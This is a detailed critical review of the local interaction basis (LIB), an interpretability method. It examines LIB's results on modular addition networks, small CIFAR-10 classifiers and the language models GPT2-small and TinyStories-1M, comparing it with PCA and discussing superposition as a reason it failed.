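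Several summaries of the work are more positive than these results. The abstract of the LIB paper says that LIB's features interact more sparsely than PCA's on both modular addition and CIFAR-10. The overview at the start of its results section makes this claim for CIFAR-10 and most layers of the language models, but not for modular addition. Apollo Research's forum post says the toy-model basis contains "only computationally-relevant features", although the LIB paper counts three LIB directions that appear unused. The post does label its graph as cherry-picked. The companion paper makes the strongest claim, calling the toy-model representations "sparse, modular and interpretable", but for modular addition, "modular" describes one selected network with a tuned setting.

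### Does it matter which layer the basis aligns with?

The method's original version, the global interaction basis, uses the derivatives of the network's outputs instead of those of the next layer's features.

The global version is closer to the theory. In the companion paper, Bushnaq and colleagues start from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. Flat directions, which have no curvature, are candidates for degeneracy. Each entry of the Hessian is an average, over all inputs, of a product of activations and output gradients. To simplify the derivation, they assume that one can average the activations and the gradients separately and then multiply, and that flat directions mostly stay within single layers. The basis then drops directions along which either the activations or the gradients are zero. The local version uses the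 next layer's gradients instead, which could lose some of this connection to the loss.

It made almost no difference in the network where Bushnaq and colleagues counted edges for both versions:

| Basis (seed 0) | Edges across attention | Edges across the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Global interaction basis | 131 | 82 |
| LIB | 133 | 82 |

The features were very similar too, and neither graph was clearly easier to interpret.

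However, much of this agreement follows from the algebra. For the layer just before the unembedding, the next layer is the output, so the two methods are the same by definition. They should also agree one layer earlier, between attention and the MLP. The unembedding is a fixed matrix, so its Jacobian is the same for every input. Once LIB has multiplied the features before the unembedding by their singular values, any change in those features has the same length as the change it causes in the logits. LIB computes its axes using only sums of squared derivatives, which depend on these lengths, so aligning with those features gives the same axes as aligning with the logits, apart from numerical error.

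The edges across the MLP therefore connect the same features in both bases, so the counts of 82 had to match. Only the features after the embedding can differ. For these, LIB summarises everything after attention by an average over inputs, while the global version follows each input through to the output. The informative comparison, 131 against 133 in a single network, suggests that this averaging loses little in a network with one attention layer and one MLP. A deeper network would be a better test, since LIB repeats the averaging at every layer. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried the global basis on the eight-layer TinyStories-1M and report similar sparsity and graphs, but they give no counts.

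So a poor choice of target layer is unlikely to explain why LIB had no clear advantage across the MLP. Both versions still use one set of axes for all inputs and allow no more features than dimensions.

Like the global interaction basis, a later method in Schiffman's *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026) combines a network's activations with its Jacobians to the output. It multiplies the centred activations by the Jacobians and takes the singular value decomposition. If the outputs are the same, this ranks features exactly as the global interaction basis does. But Schiffman uses the ranking for a different purpose, keeping only the space that the leading features span without asking whether each axis has its own meaning. Schiffman then tests whether the network still works with only this space and whether it fails without it.

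Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53. All three learned to add by rotation, but they used different frequencies, and Schiffman notes that networks can also differ in how many they use. This is a good reason to expect edge counts to vary between seeds and to be wary of relying on a single published graph.

The same experiments also make it harder to say when an edge is unnecessary. When training continued long after the networks had generalised, the space grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, but the number that had to be removed to break the network rose sharply. Schiffman attributes this to weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Splitting a computation equally between two frequencies, each at half strength, gives a penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½, compared with 1 for a single frequency at full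 strength. The networks therefore kept adding redundant copies of the same computation. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after the networks had generalised, the space stayed compact.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their networks for about 40,000 more passes after test loss dropped, with an optimizer designed to apply weight decay. Their ablation test counts how many edges are enough to do the addition, so it would remove redundant copies even if the intact network uses them. If their networks became redundant in the same way, the 133 and 82 edges that were enough in seed 0 may be only part of what the network uses.

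## What did the basis find in a small image classifier?

LIB had little room to improve on PCA in the addition network, but photographs should be a better test. The pixel patterns that vary most between photographs may reveal little about what is in them, so information about the next layer could help more. Bushnaq and colleagues got their best results with LIB on five small networks that classify photographs from CIFAR-10.

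### A weak classifier

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten equally common classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so a network receives 3,072 numbers per image.

The five networks are plain MLPs with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons, and they differ only in random seed. They classify between 46.6% and 48.4% of the test images correctly, while guessing would give 10%. That accuracy is normal for such small networks; the 85-neuron network in *Structure as Computation* (2026) levelled off at about 50%. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an accuracy of 41% for logistic regression, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the hidden layers add only about six or seven percentage points.

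Other networks are more accurate. In *How far can we go without convolution* (2015), Lin, Memisevic and Konda reached about 70% accuracy with fully connected networks that had thousands of neurons per layer, and almost 79% after adding flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the training images. Convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns all over an image, reach good accuracy much more easily. A compact one in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) came close to 75% after ten passes through the data. Bushnaq and colleagues did not adapt LIB to convolutional networks.

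A fully connected network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. It would learn just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. To recognise a curve anywhere in the image, it would have to learn the curve separately for each position, which would be hard with only 60 neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expect their networks to rely on simple cues such as hue and brightness. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017) gives the example of a linear classifier that may favour "ship" when there is a lot of blue at the sides of the image, since the blue is probably water.

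The LIB paper doesn't test this expectation, but *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) supports it indirectly. The researchers edited images from one class so that their pixel averages and covariances matched those of another. Early in training, image classifiers mostly assigned the edited images to the second class, and they became sensitive to finer structure only later. A network that never gets past 48% accuracy may remain closer to the early stage. However, covariances describe how pairs of pixels vary together, so even the early stage can involve more than colour and brightness.

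Success in this experiment would therefore show that LIB can find broad, simple quantities such as brightness and hue, but not that it can find detectors for ears or wheels. Brightness and hue also have a value in every image, whereas superposition works best for features that are usually absent. These networks probably have little need to represent more features than they have dimensions, which fits LIB's assumption of an ordinary basis.

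The team also tried earlier versions of the method on a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but the paper reports no results from it. They may have omitted this work simply because the method was still changing. The notes for the code library *rib (LIB)* contain this comment on one old formula: "we know counterexamples where this method would give bad results". CIFAR-10 is therefore the only image task with published results.

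### Fewer edges in every layer

The interaction graph for these networks has four columns of features, one for the pixels, one for each of the two hidden layers and one for the ten output scores. Edges connect neighbouring columns, so there are three sets of edges. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the edge ablation test on each set, allowing accuracy to fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

LIB needed fewer edges than PCA at every step in all five networks. In the network with seed 0, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough, although two layers of 60 neurons have 3,600 possible connections. These results are the method's clearest success and are much more consistent than those on modular addition, where LIB had no reliable advantage across the MLP.

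The 0.1-point accuracy limit allows a net change of ten correct answers on 10,000 test images, but the network's answers may change on far more than ten images. These networks get more than half the images wrong, so removing edges can correct some answers while making others wrong. For both bases, counting changed answers would be a stricter test of whether the remaining edges do the same computation.

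A more serious problem with the comparison is that part of LIB's lead follows from algebra. The last step multiplies the 60 activations of the second hidden layer by a matrix to get ten scores. Ten scores can depend on at most ten directions in that layer, so LIB keeps at most ten, while PCA keeps up to 60. The step is also linear, so the proof about linear layers applies, and each remaining LIB direction connects to exactly one direction in the output. LIB therefore can't need more than ten edges at this step, assuming the output layer holds the raw scores and not the probabilities computed from them. The paper's figure of 25 for each pair of layers must then be a loose upper limit here. PCA has up to 600 possible edges at this step, so LIB was practically certain to need fewer.

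Each of the 60 neurons in the first hidden layer responds to one weighted sum of pixel values, so at most 60 of the 3,072 input dimensions can affect the network. LIB similarly discards the others here, while PCA has a direction for every dimension in which the images vary. As in the addition network, running PCA after the linear step would have been a fairer baseline, but Bushnaq and colleagues do not report trying it on CIFAR-10.

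The step between the two hidden layers is the most informative. LIB has at most 60 × 10 = 600 possible edges there, compared with 3,600 for PCA, because LIB has already dropped most of the second layer's directions. But 25 edges are few even out of 600. If the network needs all ten directions in the second hidden layer, each has an average of only 2.5 incoming edges. The 25 edges could instead connect each of five directions in the first layer to each of five in the second, which would not be sparse, and the paper does not report how many directions the network needs. Five seem too few to keep ten classes apart with almost no loss of accuracy, so the interactions are probably sparse.

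This may be because the hidden layers behave almost linearly on most images, so that one set of axes suits nearly all of them. LIB gives one-to-one connections in linear networks, and the image classifiers perform only slightly better than a linear classifier. Bushnaq and colleagues did not test this explanation, which could be done by measuring how much the Jacobians change from image to image.

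### A direction that separates animals from vehicles

In the interaction graph for seed 0, Bushnaq and colleagues noticed a path of unusually thick edges running from the pixels to the output. They inspected the features along it and found that they all help distinguish animals from vehicles.

The network distinguishes animals from vehicles fairly well, even though nobody trained it on the two groups. For 88.2% of images, it gives the classes in the correct group a higher total probability than those in the other group. The LIB paper says that CIFAR-10 has five classes of each kind, but Krizhevsky's list has six animals and four vehicles. Always guessing "animal" would therefore be right 60% of the time, not 50%, which makes 88.2% slightly less impressive.

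The paper's main measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen animal gets a higher animal score than a randomly chosen vehicle. It does not depend on the size of the groups. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The summed probabilities have an AUROC of 0.946, and the single LIB direction in the final layer has 0.932, so that direction contains nearly all of the network's information about the distinction.

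Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with PCA by charting the four directions in each basis that best separate the two groups. LIB isolated the distinction between the groups in one direction in each layer, including the pixels, while PCA spread it over several. This pattern held across all five seeds.

The AUROC of 0.932 shows that one principal component of the ten scores separates animals from vehicles. Running PCA on the scores would have found the same component, so the figure is not itself evidence for LIB over PCA. In the output layer, LIB is PCA by construction. In the second hidden layer, each LIB direction is a rescaled copy of the output direction it connects to, so it ranks the images in the same order and has the same AUROC.

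LIB adds a way to trace this distinction back through the nonlinear layers to the pixels. A direction in pixel space is a list of 3,072 weights, one for each colour value, and can be displayed as a picture. The picture might show whether the network treats blue at the top of an image as a sign of an airplane. It might also help explain mistakes, since *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* reports that birds and airplanes are commonly confused. Bushnaq and colleagues do not describe the picture or compare LIB with a classifier trained to separate the two groups in each layer. That comparison would show how close LIB comes to the best available direction. An advantage of LIB is that nobody has to propose the distinction beforehand.

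The animal-versus-vehicle direction is the only CIFAR-10 feature that the paper interprets, which is weak evidence for its conclusion that LIB gives more interpretable representations on toy models. The results overview also cites the CIFAR-10 experiment as evidence that modularity analysis can help to find circuits, but the paper reports no modules for these networks. The team did find one meaningful path by following the thick edges, so the graph was useful even without modules.

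### Does the direction do anything else?

Whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle explains only 54% of the variance along this direction. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested that the direction might have a second function or that the remaining variance might be noise.

A figure near 54% is about what we should expect from a good but imperfect classifier. Suppose the values for animals and vehicles form two bell curves of the same width. An AUROC of 0.932 then puts their averages about 2.11 standard deviations apart. With 60% animals and 40% vehicles, the gap between the groups adds 0.6 × 0.4 × 2.11² ≈ 1.07 to the variance, and the spread within the groups adds 1. The label would then explain 1.07/2.07, or about 52%, of the variance. The remaining variance therefore isn't evidence of a second function, but it doesn't rule one out. For example, the spread among vehicles could still help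 the network tell ships from trucks.

To decide between the two explanations, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the direction's value for each image with the average for the image's true group, so all animals got one value and all vehicles got another. If the spread within each group had been important for other purposes, this should have lowered accuracy. Instead, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which the team took as evidence that the direction represents animals versus vehicles.

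Some improvement was likely, however, because the intervention uses the true label and so gives away part of the answer. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than the fact that there was one.

The paper does not estimate how large the gain should be, but its other numbers allow a rough calculation. The network puts 88.2% of images in the right group and 47.6% in the right class. An answer with the right class also has the right group, so when the network gets the group right, it gets the class right 0.476/0.882 = 54.0% of the time. If an oracle gave the network the correct group for every image, and the network did equally well within the group on the images it used to misplace, its overall accuracy would rise from 47.6% to 54.0%. The intervention raised it to 54.6%.

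The match is close, but the calculation assumes that the 1,180 misplaced images are no harder than average, and they probably are harder. If the network guessed among the remaining four or six classes for those images, it would get about a fifth of them right, and overall accuracy would reach only 50%. The calculation also assumes that the network's answer always belongs to the group with the larger total probability, but a network that gives 40% to truck, 30% to cat and 30% to dog gives animals the larger total and still answers "truck". If the answer itself fell in the right group for only 87% of images, the same calculation would give 54.7%. The half-point difference between the estimate and the result is therefore too small to be meaningful.

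The result shows that the network uses the direction. If the direction only correlated with the distinction and later layers did not use it, changing its value would have had no effect. The gain is also about as large as one could expect from perfect knowledge of the group, so the direction is unlikely to have an important second function. If it also helped to tell cats from dogs, erasing the differences within each group should have reduced accuracy, though a larger gain elsewhere could still mask a small loss.

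But the result does little to show whether LIB found a better direction than another method would have. Adding a bonus to the scores of all classes in the true group could raise the accuracy of almost any classifier. A PCA direction that partly separates animals from vehicles might also raise accuracy if it were set to the true group's average, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not report that comparison. Another useful test would be to set the direction to the wrong group's average for each image. If the direction is almost solely responsible for the distinction, as they say, the network should then classify most animals as vehicles and most vehicles as animals.

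## What happened when the basis was applied to language models?

LIB got its best results on the image classifiers, which had 60 neurons per layer and probably relied on simple cues such as brightness. Language models have to keep track of much more, and when Bushnaq and colleagues applied LIB to two small ones, the results were mostly negative. The only directions they could interpret with any confidence track a token's position in the text, and PCA finds those as well. The connections between features stayed dense.

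### Two models and very different amounts of data

GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M both read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. GPT2-small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 transformer blocks and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Each block has an attention step followed by an MLP step. TinyStories-1M has the same design but only eight blocks and a width of 64. It has about a hundredth of GPT2-small's parameters and writes short, simple stories.

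LIB's second step requires Jacobians, which take far more computation than the PCA in the first step. For GPT2-small, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore ran PCA on 50,000 sequences of web text (51 million tokens) but used only 500 sequences (512,000 tokens) for the second step, which still took around 24 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. For TinyStories-1M, a smaller model, they could use 50,000 sequences (10 million tokens) in the second step.

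The smaller model therefore had about 20 times as many tokens for the second step, which distinguishes LIB from PCA. It also needed fewer tokens, because this step estimates a matrix M with one entry for every pair of directions, and the smaller model has fewer directions. M is symmetric, so a layer with 64 dimensions has 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 different entries, and one with 768 dimensions has 295,296. For GPT2-small, about 140 times as many numbers had to be estimated from a twentieth of the data.

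### How to keep layer norm from connecting everything

Language models also contain an operation that the addition network lacked. Layer norm rescales the residual stream before each attention and MLP step, which helps to keep training stable. For a vector x, it computes

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the average of the numbers in x, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are constants that the network learns for each coordinate. Subtracting the average and applying the constants are linear operations, so researchers can merge them into the neighbouring weights. They can't do this with the division, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out, because σ changes with every input.

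Layer norm's division by σ is a problem for a method that looks for sparse connections. If one feature grows, σ grows and every other feature shrinks a little, so every feature going into layer norm affects every feature coming out. In GPT2-small that makes 768 × 768 = 589,824 connections, nearly all of which reflect only this shared rescaling.

Bushnaq and colleagues dealt with this by splitting layer norm into two layers. The first calculates the variance and adds it to the residual stream as an extra feature. The second divides all the other features by the square root of that variance. They kept the variance outside the LIB transformation so that it could not mix with other features. In the ideal case, each of the two layers has 768 edges that carry a feature straight through and another 768 that run to or from the variance, for a total of 3,072 edges instead of 589,824. The split does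 not change the network's output.

The split worked as intended. In the interaction graph for GPT2-small, the layer norm edges were mostly one-to-one, except those involving the variance. But the split gathers the all-to-all influence into a single hub without removing it, so anyone following a computation through the graph still has to decide when a path through the variance matters.

Another option is to remove layer norm altogether. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT2-small a few months after working on LIB. He replaced the layer norms gradually while training the model further on 500 million tokens. Baroni, Heimersheim and colleagues then extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2. On web text, their GPT2-small without layer norm had a loss only 0.07 higher than a version they trained for just as long with layer norm.

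Models without layer norm would be a cleaner test of LIB, but I would not expect a large improvement, because LIB's split had already dealt with most of the clutter from layer norm. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping some activations for others. It was no more accurate without layer norm, so they suspect that other nonlinear parts of the network cause its errors. LIB also relies on gradients, so those parts could cause errors in it too.

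### Four directions that track position

Bushnaq and colleagues show directions from block 6, in the middle of GPT2-small, and say that other blocks look similar. They were able to interpret the four directions that LIB ranked highest. All four track a token's position in the text, which explains about 97% of their variance.

The top direction separates the first token from all the others. The second rises steadily with token position, while the third and fourth rise and fall in waves. Together, the second, third and fourth directions can trace a helix, with each token slightly higher than the one before.

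Researchers already knew about this helix. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each of its 1,024 possible positions and adds it to the vector for the token. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) ran PCA on these vectors and found that three dimensions explain about 90% of their variance in GPT-2 small. Plotted in those dimensions, the vectors form a helix. Yedidia left position 0 out of the plots because it was always an outlier, which fits with LIB giving position 0 its own direction.

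The outlier's size helps explain why it dominates. According to Baroni and colleagues, the first token's vector in models with layer norm is typically almost ten times as long as the others. Variance depends on squared length, so a vector ten times as long counts 100 times as much. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the first token alone contributes about a tenth as much as the other 1,023 together. If most of that contribution lies along one direction, PCA will rank the direction near the top without any information about the next layer.

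Bushnaq and colleagues also found positional directions with PCA, so finding them did not require the Jacobians. Position is also an easy case for LIB because it has a value for every token. Success with position is therefore weak evidence that LIB can find features for names, topics or grammar, which are absent from most tokens.

### Directions that only seem to have a meaning

To interpret the other directions, Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the pieces of text on which each direction had its highest and lowest values, and at examples from four ranges in between. They needed the lowest values because a LIB direction, unlike a feature of a standard sparse autoencoder, can take large negative values.

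Feature 105 was the more promising of the two features the team discusses in detail. Its highest values fall on the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Nugent" in "Ted Nugent", "Nicotero" in "Greg Nicotero" and the beginning of "Tupperware". In one intermediate range, the surnames of John C. Wright and Bruce Coddle also fit, but other examples in the intermediate ranges have nothing to do with names. The team calls the direction "somewhat interpretable".

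Feature 109 shows that the extremes can be misleading. Most of its highest values fall on the word "Hawk" in the name of one graphics card, and others fall on surnames that begin with H. Its lowest values are mostly on the token "cos" and similar ones. Interpreting the feature as separating words that start with H from words like "cos" fits these extremes but not the examples in between, so it can't predict the feature's value on ordinary text. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that this interpretation is probably wrong and worry that a few outliers in the dataset determine what the extremes look like.

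They also picked three directions from the same block at random. Features 82 and 477 had no clear interpretation. Feature 304 had its most negative values on words related to watching, but again the rest of its range did not fit this pattern.

An earlier experiment suggests that even the pattern in feature 105 is weak evidence. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an older language model from Google. For each neuron, they collected the ten sentences that activated it most, and two people checked whether the sentences had something in common. Both people found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%). When the researchers repeated this with random directions, both found a pattern for 27 of 33 (82%). For sets of ten random sentences, both found a pattern 14% of the time.

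The patterns also changed with the source of the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when they used questions from the website Quora, but to dated historical events when they used sentences from Wikipedia. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. One reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

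The BERT experiment used whole sentences and the final layer, while the LIB experiment used single tokens and the middle of GPT2-small, so the percentages may not carry over. But the BERT experiment shows that top examples may not distinguish a well-chosen basis from an arbitrary one, which is the comparison needed to evaluate LIB. Bushnaq and colleagues were right to check the middle of the range, which is a stricter test. However, they did not compare LIB with randomly rotated axes, so it is unclear whether LIB and PCA directions are any easier to interpret than random ones.

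The researchers thought PCA directions looked about the same as LIB directions, and they conclude that LIB's second step "does not seem to aid interpretability, as we hoped it might". They also judged sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret than LIB's, a judgement they call subjective. They report no scores for any of the three methods and no blind comparison.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) produced such scores by using one language model to write an explanation of each feature from its strongest examples, and another to judge from that explanation whether the feature was active on highlighted tokens in a set of texts. A score like this could have revealed a small difference between LIB and PCA that a person browsing examples would miss. It is unlikely to have changed the overall conclusion, since the LIB team had trouble finding even one clear feature apart from position.

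### Which connections made sense?

LIB could still have been useful if the connections between directions were simple, as they were for the path that separates animals from vehicles in the image classifier. Bushnaq and colleagues drew the interaction graph for block 6 and inspected it by hand. They showed only the first 50 features in each layer and shrank the two thickest edges to make the graph readable.

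The researchers could explain two patterns in the graph, and both involve position. The variance in layer norm receives its strongest edge from the direction that marks the first token, which makes sense because that token's vector is unusually long. The two highest-ranked directions, which mark the first token and count the position, have strong edges to most of the features after the attention step. This also makes sense, because attention often depends on where tokens are. In one of the original GPT-2 models, Baroni and colleagues found that about 55% of attention heads direct at least 30% of their attention to the first token.

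Bushnaq and colleagues "cannot make much sense" of the rest of the graph. The edges across the attention and MLP steps were too dense to follow by hand, and the features they connected mostly had no clear meaning.

### How many edges did the models need?

The team repeated the edge ablation test, this time stopping when the cross-entropy loss had risen by 0.1. This loss is higher when a model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next.

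A rise of 0.1 in loss means the model's typical probability for the correct token falls by about 10%, since e^(−0.1) is 0.905. For comparison, Baroni and colleagues measured a loss of 3.10 for GPT2-small and 2.81 for GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, on the same web text, so the limit is about a third of the gap between the two models. It is also larger than the effect of removing every layer norm from GPT2-small, which raised the loss by 0.07, though that model was trained further to adapt to the change.

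With this generous limit, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in GPT2-small in either basis. This sounds like a lot, but it leaves far too many edges for a person to read:

| Share of edges removed | Edges left between two layers of 768 features | Average edges into each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 118,000 | 154 |
| 90% | about 59,000 | 77 |
| 95% | about 29,000 | 38 |

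The true numbers may be higher because some layers in LIB's version of the transformer contain both the residual stream and another component's output, so they may have more than 768 dimensions. By comparison, one of the image classifiers needed only 25 of up to 3,600 edges (0.7%) between its hidden layers.

As in the addition network, these percentages may only reflect how few features the model needs. If it needs 30% of the features in each of two adjacent layers, connecting all of them takes 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the possible edges, so the other 91% are unnecessary. Percentages from 80% to 95% could arise this way if the model needed between 45% and 22% of its features. Counting the features the language models need would help rule this out, but the paper gives such counts only for the addition network.

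The limit also applies to each step separately. GPT2-small has 24 attention and MLP steps, and following a computation from input to output requires a sparse graph of all of them at once. If the increases in loss from each step simply added up, cutting edges in every step would raise the loss by 2.4. They may not add up that way, but a graph of the whole network that kept the total increase within 0.1 would probably need even more edges per step than the table shows.

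### Was LIB sparser than PCA?

In GPT2-small, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the differences were small and noisy. In TinyStories-1M, LIB needed fewer edges in every attention and MLP layer. Results for the layer norm steps were mixed and differed a lot between the models, but Bushnaq and colleagues give them little weight because layer norm is very sparse in both bases after the split.

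The pattern in GPT2-small is roughly the reverse of the one in the addition network, where LIB always did better across attention and had no clear advantage across the MLP. The small number of Jacobians might explain part of this. The random-sign shortcut for computing them is exact for an MLP, which treats each position separately, but it adds noise for attention, which mixes positions. This noise averages out less over 500 sequences than over 50,000. However, the team found that the random signs caused little error compared with the limited dataset, so the shortage of text was probably the larger problem.

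Accounts of these results differ on how much sparser LIB made the interactions. The LIB paper's overview lists sparser interactions in "most layers of the language models" among the main findings. In its detailed results, the paper reports that slightly more edges can be removed with LIB in GPT2-small, and calls the comparison noisy. In their forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues write that sparsity increased "only slightly" for TinyStories-1M and "not at all" for GPT2-small.

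The statements about GPT2-small are compatible if the gain is no larger than the noise, and the forum post is the safer summary. The team could train five copies of the toy networks and check whether LIB did better each time, but they had only one copy of each language model. They do not report recomputing the bases from different samples of text, which would have shown how much the edge counts vary. For TinyStories-1M, LIB's lead in all 16 attention and MLP layers is hard to attribute to chance, even though layers of one network are not independent trials.

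LIB also failed to reveal any modules. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a modularity test at the start of their language-model results, but they report no scores or groupings and state the finding only in their conclusion, so it is hard to judge how thoroughly they searched. The result is still believable because the graph is so dense. An average feature has dozens of incoming edges, and two positional directions connect to most of what attention produces, so almost any division into groups has to cut many connections.

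Sparser connections do seem to be possible in language models. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* trained overcomplete sets of features before and after an MLP in Pythia models, and penalized every nonzero entry in the Jacobian between them. The connections were much sparser than those between ordinary sparse autoencoders. They were also sparser than the same method achieved in a model with random weights, which suggests that training creates some of this structure. The LIB experiments had no such control, so it is unclear how much of the 80% to 95% would also appear in an untrained network.

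### Would more data have helped?

Bushnaq and colleagues see two possible reasons for LIB's better results on TinyStories-1M. LIB may work better on smaller models, or the larger dataset may have given a better basis. They did not repeat the GPT2-small experiment with more data to find out. Even if LIB had improved as much as it did on TinyStories-1M, and the share of removable edges had risen from about 80% to 90%, they would not have considered the result good enough. About 59,000 edges would still remain between two layers, and they doubted that this reduction would make a new kind of interpretability work possible.

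That is a good reason to stop developing the method. A full rerun matching the 50,000 sequences used for TinyStories-1M would also have taken about 2,400 GPU-hours, or 100 days on a single A100, if compute time grows in proportion to the number of sequences. But without that rerun, a poor estimate of the basis remains one possible reason for the weak results on GPT2-small. Another, which the team suspects, is that language models use an overcomplete set of features.

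The team could have narrowed this down with much less compute by recomputing the basis for TinyStories-1M from only 500 sequences. If LIB's lead over PCA had disappeared, a shortage of data would be a likely explanation for GPT2-small too. If the lead had survived, model size would be the better guess, although a layer with 768 dimensions may need more data than one with 64.

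## Why did the method fail on language models?

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed on language models because these models use superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. No ordinary basis can then give each feature its own axis. They did not test this explanation, and there may be others. Derivatives may miss some interactions, the team may have used too little text, one set of axes may not suit every input, or interactions in language models may be dense in any basis.

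### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows how superposition would defeat LIB. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Only one feature is active at a time, and all three are equally common and equally strong. The next layer has three ReLU neurons, each of which reads one direction:

y_i = ReLU(w_i · x), with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

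When feature 1 is active with value *s*, the activation vector is *s*w₁ and the first neuron outputs *s*. Because the cosine of 120 degrees is −½, the other two neurons receive −*s*/2 and output zero. The next layer therefore recovers all three features exactly from two numbers. This depends on the features being sparse. If features 1 and 2 were both active with value *s*, their neurons would each output only *s*/2.

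LIB starts with PCA, which finds no preferred direction here because the activations vary equally in all directions. Whitening multiplies both coordinates by the same constant, which doesn't affect the later steps.

The second step uses the Jacobians. When feature 1 is active, only the first neuron is on, so the Jacobian has a single nonzero row, w₁, and JᵀJ is w₁w₁ᵀ. Averaging over the three features gives

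M = ⅓(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ) = ½ I

where I is the identity matrix. All directions then have the same singular value, so LIB has no reason to prefer any of them, and chance differences in the sample decide which axes it returns. (LIB would also rotate the axes of the three outputs, but that leaves M unchanged, so the example keeps the outputs as they are.)

None of these axes can give a sparse graph. An output needs one incoming edge if its direction lies along an axis, and two otherwise. No two of the three directions are perpendicular, so at most one of them can lie along an axis in any perpendicular pair.

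| Description of the layer | Possible edges | Edges needed for exact outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best pair of perpendicular axes | 6 | 5 |
| Best pair of axes at any angle | 6 | 4 |
| The three true features | 9 | 3 |

In a real network, some features are stronger or more common than others, so M would not be an exact multiple of the identity. LIB would then produce definite directions, but its two axes still could not match all three features.

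The example illustrates the mechanism, but it doesn't determine how an edge ablation test would turn out. If one axis lies along w₁, removing two of the five edges only shrinks the second and third outputs by a quarter. A test that tolerates some error might therefore count three edges.

### How much would superposition explain?

The problem could be much worse in a wide layer. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036, so a layer can hold far more than 768 directions that barely interfere with one another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if a network represents features as directions, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The proof doesn't establish how much of this capacity language models use.

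In such a layer, any ordinary axis overlaps slightly with almost every feature, so a single connection between two features in adjacent layers would appear as faint connections between nearly all 589,824 pairs of axes. Thousands of these feature connections would add up to a dense graph whichever axes one chose, which is roughly what LIB and PCA both produced for GPT2-small.

Superposition would also explain why LIB did better on the toy networks, which probably have enough dimensions for all their features. It could also explain LIB's one success on GPT2-small, finding directions that track position, because position information is always present and can't easily share its dimensions with other features.

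In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a mixed case that fits these results well. A network might divide its activation space into subspaces, some with sparse features that outnumber the dimensions and others with a few features that are not sparse. LIB could then find good axes in the subspaces with a few non-sparse features and fail in the rest.

However, language models differ from the toy networks in many ways besides superposition, including their size, their layer norm and the amount of data available per dimension. The results for TinyStories-1M also don't quite fit the superposition explanation. Its layers have only 64 dimensions, so their features should be crowded, yet LIB beat PCA more consistently there than in GPT2-small. The explanation could still hold, because simple stories may need fewer features and because LIB can beat PCA while both graphs remain dense.

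Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence that superposition was the problem, since they allow for it and the LIB team found their features easier to interpret than LIB features. But a feature can look meaningful even if the network doesn't use it. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* cites a finding that ordinary sparse autoencoders get about the same automated interpretability scores on transformers with random weights as on trained ones.

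A toy experiment could test the explanation more directly. Researchers could train small networks on data with a known number of sparse features, increase that number past the number of dimensions, and see whether LIB stops working at that point. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks would be a good starting point because their features are known in advance.

### Could the gradients have missed something?

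A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' forum post suggested that saturated softmaxes might explain the failure. Attention uses the softmax function to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, their weights are about 0.99995 and 0.00005. A small change to the higher score barely affects the weights, since the derivative is only about 0.000045, but reducing that score to 0 would divide the attention equally between the two tokens. LIB builds its axes from derivatives at the actual activations, so it could treat a feature that controls this score as unimportant.

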